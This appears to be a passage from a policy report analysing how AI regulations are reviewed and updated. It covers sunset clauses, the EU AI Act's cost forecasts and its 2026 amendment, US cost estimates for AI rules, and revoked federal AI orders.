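Some bills instead put the expiry date on an exemption from rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, also from September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. When a waiver lapses, the ordinary rule applies again, so a company that wants to keep its waiver has to apply in time and provide the evidence. This works better than most arrangements because the company has the data.

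In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban would have suspended those laws without repealing them, so any that states had not rewritten by 2035 would have come back into force unchanged.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on yearly reports and stay in force until someone changes them.

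### What decided the outcome

Expiry dates led to real revision when a lapse would have hurt everyone whose agreement was needed and someone had prepared a proposal well before the date. Drug fees meet both conditions. Texas meets the second, and most of its agencies also meet the first. Renewal became routine when one vote or signature covered many rules, as in Idaho before 2019, or when officials started late. Rules lapsed by accident when a single person or chamber could block renewal and the people a lapse would hurt had no say, or when the agency had too few staff to do the reviews.

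An expiry date would work badly for the hypothetical hacking rule. If the rule lapsed, each of the 12 developers would save $3 million a year, and the companies that criminals attack would bear the loss. Developers would therefore have no reason to help renew it and some reason to delay renewal. Legislators could change this by putting something developers want, such as protection from conflicting state rules, in the same law with the same expiry date. Both sides would then lose something if the law expired, though developers would also have more to bargain for.

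Expiry dates are also hard to time. The drug law's five-year cycle suits an industry where a product takes a decade to develop, but it would be far too slow for a rule whose fit to the technology halves every year. Congress could hardly renegotiate an AI law every few months. In the two-period example, an expiry date was the wrong default whenever the expected harm without the rule exceeded the rule's cost.

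A narrower clause might avoid both difficulties. The law could make the general duty to test for hacking ability permanent and let only the named test expire, say every six months, unless the regulator confirmed or replaced it. If the regulator missed the date, developers would still have to test and justify their choice of method until a new test arrived. Someone would need to assess the old test before each expiry date. Frazier suggests that university law centres could evaluate AI laws independently, although judging a hacking test would take an institute with AISI's technical skills. He also proposes "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until the regulator shows that it can enforce it. California's privacy agency fell behind on its own rules, and a court postponed their enforcement. A regulator that has to confirm or replace a test twice a year would need its staff in place before the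 first expiry date.

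## What has happened to AI rules so far

AI rules are too new for the kind of retrospective study that economists have made of rules on egg safety and lead in petrol. The oldest duties in the EU's AI Act, its bans on certain practices, have applied only since February 2025. But governments have published cost forecasts for several AI rules, and the EU and the United States have changed or dropped some of these rules. The AI Act has the fullest record, since it had an impact analysis, contains several review clauses and has been amended once.

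### What the Commission forecast in 2021

The Commission published its impact analysis in April 2021, with its proposal for the AI Act. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had rejected a first draft in December 2020 and accepted a revised one in March. Staff compared five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, binding rules for high-risk uses, those rules plus voluntary codes for everything else, and binding rules for all AI. They chose the fourth. High-risk uses included screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Suppliers of such systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow human oversight and test for accuracy.

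For an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, the Commission expected the supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting these requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. A business using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff to oversee it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives the assessment's maximum for compliance and administrative costs as €10,000, though the supplier's two costs can add up to €14,500. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to count as high-risk.

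In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, published a much higher estimate, claiming that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. It started from a calculation by the Commission's own consultants that a supplier might spend about €29,000 to comply on a €170,000 system, or 17% of its value. The consultants replied that this figure applied to a company that did not already meet any of the requirements, and that the requirements would cover only about one system in ten.

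The two sides disagreed about the baseline, but neither had measured how much of the required work suppliers already did. If a supplier of medical software already does three-quarters of the required testing and record-keeping, the extra cost falls from €29,000 to about €7,000, which is close to the Commission's estimate. If only a tenth of systems are high-risk, the average cost across all AI spending falls from 17% to 1.7%, even if every supplier starts from nothing.

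Nobody can settle the argument yet because the high-risk duties have not started. The first actual compliance costs will come after December 2027, more than six years after the forecast. But Niestadt reports that Commission staff conceded in 2025 that several costs could be higher than the 2021 assessment estimated.

One reason is that the Act relies on technical standards that did not exist. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty, which is much cheaper than working out what "appropriate" accuracy means. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), an online guide last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that date and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published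 one standard, on quality management. The American fuel standard failed in a similar way, because it depended on factories that nobody had built.

The forecast's larger gap was that it estimated costs only for a system with a particular purpose and a price of around €170,000. OpenAI's GPT-4, released two years later, cost more than $100 million to train and was not built for a particular purpose, so the forecast gave no estimate of what regulating it would cost or what harm that would prevent.

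### Rules that no impact analysis covered

Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models over the next two years. This account comes from Uuk, whose institute had pointed out the gap in August 2021. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations among member states, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France took over the chair in January 2022 and proposed regulating general-purpose AI separately from other AI. Late that year, at about the time ChatGPT appeared, the member states agreed that suppliers should have some duties. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed a tiered system for what it called foundation models. Negotiators merged the two positions in December 2023, agreeing on basic duties for every supplier, with lighter ones for open-source models and stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk".

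The member states' version of the Act left the detailed duties to a later measure, which the Commission could adopt only after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The final law dropped that step and put the duties in the Act itself, so they took effect without any official forecast of their costs or benefits.

Schrepel and Uuk largely agree about the facts of this history, but Schrepel reads it as a failure of the Act's design, while Uuk considers the process a success. Uuk is right that work on the gap began a year before ChatGPT, but the work was slow. The political agreement came 28 months after the institute's warning. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, five years after the warning. The 2026 amendment is better evidence of how well the EU can change a law already in force.

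The December 2023 deal also introduced the threshold of 10^25 operations. If a model exceeds it, the law presumes that the model has systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as risky. Probably only one or two models were above the threshold when negotiators chose it, but the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 by the middle of 2025.

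### Cost estimates for American rules

American officials have forecast the cost of two sets of AI rules in some detail. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, describes both forecasts and compares them with estimates from chatbots.

The first set comes from California's privacy agency, which proposed rules on automated decisions and on risk assessments for handling personal data. A business that used software to make significant decisions about housing, jobs or credit would have to tell people beforehand and let them opt out. Economists hired by the state estimated that this would take a programmer 240 to 360 hours in the first year, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business at $91.14 an hour. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would be affected, so they calculated the cost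 for 25%, 50% and 100% of them and took the average, which was about $835 million.

That single number does not show most of the uncertainty. If a quarter of the businesses spend 240 hours each, the first-year cost is about $286 million. If all of them spend 360 hours each, it is about $1.7 billion, six times as much. Rinehart objects to the averaging for a similar reason and recalculates the costs over ten years. Using official wages and partial coverage, he gets $18 billion to $28 billion. If every business hired consultants at market rates, the figure would reach $210 billion. He thinks that case is extreme and prefers $31 billion to $49 billion, which assumes full coverage at official wages. None of these figures includes benefits.

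The estimate may still have done some good. In 2025, after heavy criticism of the cost, the agency narrowed its rules, and its forecast of the whole package's first-year cost fell from about $3.5 billion to about $1.2 billion. Supporters of impact analysis say it works this way, with critics attacking a published number and officials then finding a cheaper version. The estimate couldn't show whether the cheaper version protects people as well.

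The other forecast is for a federal rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024. It would have required developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total and thought that between zero and 15 companies would have to file them. Rinehart divides 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours a year per company.

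He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours for the first year.

| First-year hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140, Grok 380 |

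Rinehart concludes that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did, and that officials probably underestimate costs. His results don't quite support this. ChatGPT's estimate for the federal rule is lower than the official one, and Grok's is only 14% higher. For California's rule on automated decisions, both ends of ChatGPT's range are lower than those of the official range. The chatbots' estimates of California's costs after the first year are all higher than the official forecast. That forecast was crude, because the economists simply assumed that later years would cost 15–30% of the first.

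The 333 hours are also a poor benchmark. Rinehart divided the bureau's total of 5,000 hours by 15 companies, the most the bureau expected, which gives the lowest possible average. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours, close to Claude's estimate of 1,140. The number of companies Rinehart divided by could therefore explain almost all of the gap between the official estimate and the highest chatbot estimate.

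A more basic problem with using chatbots as a check is that nobody knows the right answer. The models had no records of what companies spent on these rules, because no company had yet complied with them. Today's models are far stronger than those of early 2025, but they would lack the same records. Rinehart accepts that the estimates are "heroic" and presents them as a way to explore scenarios. They are quite helpful for that purpose, because a range of 280 to 1,140 hours is more informative than the single figure of 333. There is also reason for caution about his conclusion, since officials overestimated the costs of environmental rules more often than they underestimated them. Paperwork estimates err in both directions. Rinehart cites a review by Congress's auditors that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by over 12 million hours.

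For the federal rule, the disagreement over cost hardly mattered. At $100 an hour, roughly what California's economists assumed for lawyers, 5,000 hours cost $500,000 a year. The largest figure Rinehart quotes, from the head of a payments company, was $815,500 per company, or about $12 million for 15 companies. Suppose that reporting cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by a hundredth of its value. The rule would break even if that chance was 0.05% at the low cost, or 1.2% at the high one. Someone who expects such an accident once in 50 years, a 2% chance each year, would support the rule on either estimate. The argument should have been about whether quarterly reports reduce the risk at all, which the official estimate did not address.

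The UK study by Frontier Economics has the same limitation. Officials in Brussels, London, Sacramento and Washington counted costs in money or hours and described the benefits in words.

### How the AI Act can be updated

The Act has several ways to change after adoption, and they differ a good deal in speed and reach.

| Provision | What it can change | Timing | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly assessment of the bans and the list of high-risk uses | Nothing directly; the Commission reports to the Parliament and member states | Every year from August 2025 | First report in May 2026 |
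| Delegated acts on high-risk uses | Uses within eight areas already in the Act, such as employment and policing | Any time | First yearly report recommended none |
| Delegated acts on general-purpose models | The 10^25 threshold, and extra benchmarks or indicators | Any time | 2026 amendment kept the power and left the number alone |
| Four-yearly evaluation | Nothing directly; covers new areas of high-risk use, transparency and supervision | By August 2028 | Not yet due |
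| Ordinary legislation | Anything | Any time | 2026 amendment |

The threshold is the part most likely to go out of date, and a delegated act is the natural way to correct it. The Parliament and the member states have three months to object before the act takes effect, and either can extend that by three more. If a rule's fit to the technology halves every year, it loses about 16% of its fit in three months and 29% in six. These figures exclude the time the Commission needs to consult experts and write the measure. Even so, the process is much faster than any of the American rulemakings described earlier, and the Commission could start it today.

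The power to make these changes has its own expiry date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the 2026 amendment, restates that the Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the member states object. Automatic renewal is the safer default, because the Commission can still update the numbers if everyone forgets about the deadline.

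The Commission has also used a quicker method, which is to issue guidelines. In July 2025 it published guidelines explaining that it would generally treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model could generate text, images or video. The Act doesn't contain this figure. Guidelines don't bind courts, but developers have good reason to follow them because the Commission enforces these duties. The Commission can change the figure at any time without legislators' approval.

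A threshold review needs current information about models, and the Commission has begun to collect it. In November 2026 the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on recent changes in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which should give it evidence that published tests would not provide.

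### The first yearly review

The Commission was due to finish its first yearly assessment by August 2025. *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it had missed that date. The Commission published the assessment on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

For the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials asked member states for their views and ran a public consultation, which drew 547 responses. They also reviewed 3,791 reports in a database of AI incidents that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiles largely from news stories. Nearly half of the incidents were outside the Act's scope or fell under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Officials looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents to see whether the Act's bans or its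 list of high-risk uses covered them.

They recommended no change to the list of high-risk uses. They found one gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse. They marked several other subjects for monitoring, including therapy chatbots, debt collection and political disinformation.

The method was sensible, but the timing made the assessment nearly useless as a review of effects. The duties on high-risk systems had not started, and national authorities could not yet enforce the bans. Most member states correctly told the Commission that it was too early to change anything. An assessment made that early can identify harms that the law omits, but it can't measure whether the law works. The yearly review cycle began when the Act entered into force in August 2024, but starting it when the duties applied would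 have been more useful.

The report was also almost a year out of date when it appeared, because the incidents it covered ran only to the end of May 2025. One member state had suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malicious software that could damage critical infrastructure. Officials replied that existing laws on cybersecurity and computer crime seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, and marked the subject for monitoring. They may well have been right that a ban was the wrong tool, since hacking is already a crime. But a month before the report came out, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack, and the Commission's evidence was too old to reflect that.

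Therapy chatbots show a limit of the yearly review. A member state and several respondents asked the Commission to classify them as high-risk. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it belongs to one of the Act's eight areas, and it concluded that most of these chatbots did not fit any use on the list. Adding an area requires legislation, and the Commission does not have to consider new areas until August 2028, a long wait given that many people already rely on these chatbots.

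### How legislators amended the Act in 2026

On 19 November 2025, six months before the yearly report appeared, the Commission proposed amending the Act. The main change would delay the high-risk duties, due to start on 2 August 2026, until the Commission had confirmed that standards or similar guidance were available. Companies would then have six months to comply for the listed uses and 12 months for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

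This trigger was much like O'Keefe and Frazier's, because the duty would take effect once compliance became practical, or on a fixed date at the latest. In March 2026 the member states and the Parliament both adopted negotiating positions that replaced the trigger with the two fixed dates. They also added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

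Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The member states adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Those duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

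The whole process took a little over eight months, which is quick for the EU. In 2026, AI systems twice went from failing a test to beating it in about the same time.

The official reason for the delay was that the standards and the national authorities that would enforce the duties were behind schedule. Legislators concluded that the benefits of starting on time did not justify the added costs to companies. Industry groups agreed. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) called for settling the delay first, so that legislators could examine without time pressure whether the Act works. The Commission also had the broader aim of making EU companies more competitive by cutting regulation, and digital rights groups suspected that this was the real reason.

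The pressure came from the original start date. If legislators had done nothing, thousands of companies would have faced duties in August 2026 without the standards they needed. Few of the people who had to agree wanted that, so they had a strong reason to compromise, as Congress does each time the drug-fee law is about to lapse. As in Texas, others used the bill to pass unrelated measures. Besides the new ban, the bill moved most AI in machinery out of the Act and into separate machinery rules, extended privileges for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and weakened the duty to train staff in using AI. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that if this becomes normal, the EU's digital laws will be "permanently open to pressure" whenever safeguards are inconvenient.

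Other critics think the amendment did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She had wanted the EU to reduce the demands on high-risk systems and thinks it merely gave itself more time. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same problem in late 2027, this time without the Commission's trigger. Only one standard was ready 14 months before the new date.

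The delay also gives companies 16 more months to put high-risk systems on the market before the duties begin. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although suppliers and public authorities must bring systems meant for public authorities into line by August 2030. The extra time matters less for products that change often, as most AI systems do, provided that regulators treat a switch to a new underlying model as a significant change.

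### An amendment without an impact analysis

The European Commission published a staff paper on the proposal's expected savings but did not produce an impact analysis. It described the amendments as "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could usefully compare. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch complained in *The AI Omnibus* of "weak evidence, no proper impact assessment" and a rushed timetable. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, says in *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* that the wider package makes substantive changes without properly assessing them.

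The negotiations showed that the critics are right. The Commission said there were no options to compare, but the legislators chose a different option from the Commission's on the most important point. The Commission also proposed a six-month transition period for labelling AI-generated content, the Parliament's committees wanted three months, and the final law gives four. One industry group wanted fixed dates for the high-risk duties, while an association of small firms wanted to tie them to the standards. A short analysis could have compared keeping the date, fixing a later one and waiting for the standards.

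The Commission expected the amendment to save businesses and authorities between €297 million and €433 million. Niestadt gives a similar upper figure and lists the main savings: €223 million from ending companies' duty to train their staff in AI, €68 million to €204 million from the delay, and €2.5 million from easier rules for medium-sized firms.

Staff training therefore accounts for about half of the highest estimate and three-quarters of the lowest. But instead of ending that duty, the legislators replaced it with a milder one, to take measures that support staff in learning about AI, so some of the forecast saving will not appear. Niestadt describes the savings as yearly, but postponing a duty by 16 months presumably saves money only while the postponement lasts. In its explanation of the proposal, the Commission did not estimate what people might lose while the safeguards are missing.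 It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same duties would apply in the end.

The Commission had some excuse for not waiting for a full impact analysis, which can take a year, because it would have missed the August deadline. But that deadline had been in the law since 2024, and the standards bodies had missed their first date by April 2025. The Commission has used this excuse before. *RWE omnibus project*, by RegWatchEurope, a network of national bodies that check the quality of regulation, cites the EU Ombudsman's finding that the Commission had interpreted urgency broadly in earlier proposals and not justified it well enough. For one of those proposals, it set a Saturday evening deadline for a step that should take at least ten working days.

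### What the review clause contributed

The yearly review did not influence the delay. The Commission proposed the delay before finishing the review, for reasons unrelated to the list of high-risk uses.

There is a stronger case that the Commission's annual review of the AI Act's prohibitions contributed to the new ban on sexual deepfakes. The amendment's preamble cites the clause that requires the review, and the Commission's report found that the existing bans left this gap. The report came out on 20 May, 13 days after the negotiators had agreed on the ban. But by 11 March, Bertuzzi reported, the Commission had already told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the Parliament, in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. The member states adopted their position on 13 March. Legislators and governments were already pressing for the ban, so it would probably have passed without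 the review, although the Commission's answer made clear that the law needed changing.

A review can help in this way even if nobody reads the final report, because officials already working on a subject can answer a legislator's question quickly. This review would have helped more if its findings had appeared on time, in August 2025, when the Commission had not yet written its proposal and could have included the ban from the start.

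The EU took no more than nine months to amend the Act, which was already in force. That is faster than Schrepel's account of it might lead one to expect. But the legislators moved dates, eased some duties and added a ban, all within the Act's existing structure. They did not have to rethink how it sorts AI systems, which they had to do in 2022 and 2023. This shows that the EU can make modest corrections quickly when a deadline forces it to, but not whether it could redesign the Act at the same speed.

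### American federal rules

The United States has changed its federal AI rules faster than the EU, mostly by abandoning them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. These thresholds were interim, and the order required the Commerce Secretary to define better technical conditions and update them regularly. Advocates of provisional rules recommend this kind of planned revision. The reporting rule with the 5,000-hour estimate was meant to implement this part of the order.

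President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Three days later he directed officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order. Officials had to check only whether each measure conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American leadership in AI, not whether the reports had been useful or what they had cost. California, New York and Illinois all use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in their own laws.

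The rule on chip exports lasted an even shorter time. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that divided the world into three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and rivals such as China remained largely cut off. The department invited comments until 15 May, the day companies were due to start complying with most of the rule. On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, arguing that it burdened companies and would damage relations with dozens of countries.

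That rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. This was a clever way to keep the threshold from becoming outdated, because the limit would have risen as open models improved, without anyone having to revise it. Its obvious weakness was that a careless developer could have loosened the rule for everyone by releasing a more powerful open model. The idea was worth testing, but because the rule was repealed, nobody knows how it would have worked.

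A review clause would not have saved either rule, because the new administration objected to their purpose and no evidence about their effects would have changed its mind. Executive action made the rules quick to adopt and would have made their thresholds quick to correct, but it also let a successor remove them in a day. The EU needed eight months and the consent of two institutions to postpone duties under its AI rules. That slowness is a drawback when a rule is wrong, but it also lets a company investing in compliance be fairly sure that the duty will still exist next year.

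In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies how to manage risks from their own use of AI. In April 2025 the new administration replaced those instructions but kept much of their substance, including testing before use, a written assessment of each high-impact system and continued monitoring. The instructions bind only the government, and officials had a year's experience with them, which probably made them easier to revise than to discard.

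For private developers, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on a voluntary framework. The government can revise such a framework quickly, and a company can ignore it if it is badly out of date, so mistakes do less harm than they would in a binding rule. Its weakness is that a developer can decline to describe its tests, incidents or costs, and the developers with the worst results have the most reason to decline. If Congress later considers a binding rule, officials will have to estimate what it would add to what developers already do. They would have detailed information mainly about the companies that took part, along with whatever state laws require developers to publish.
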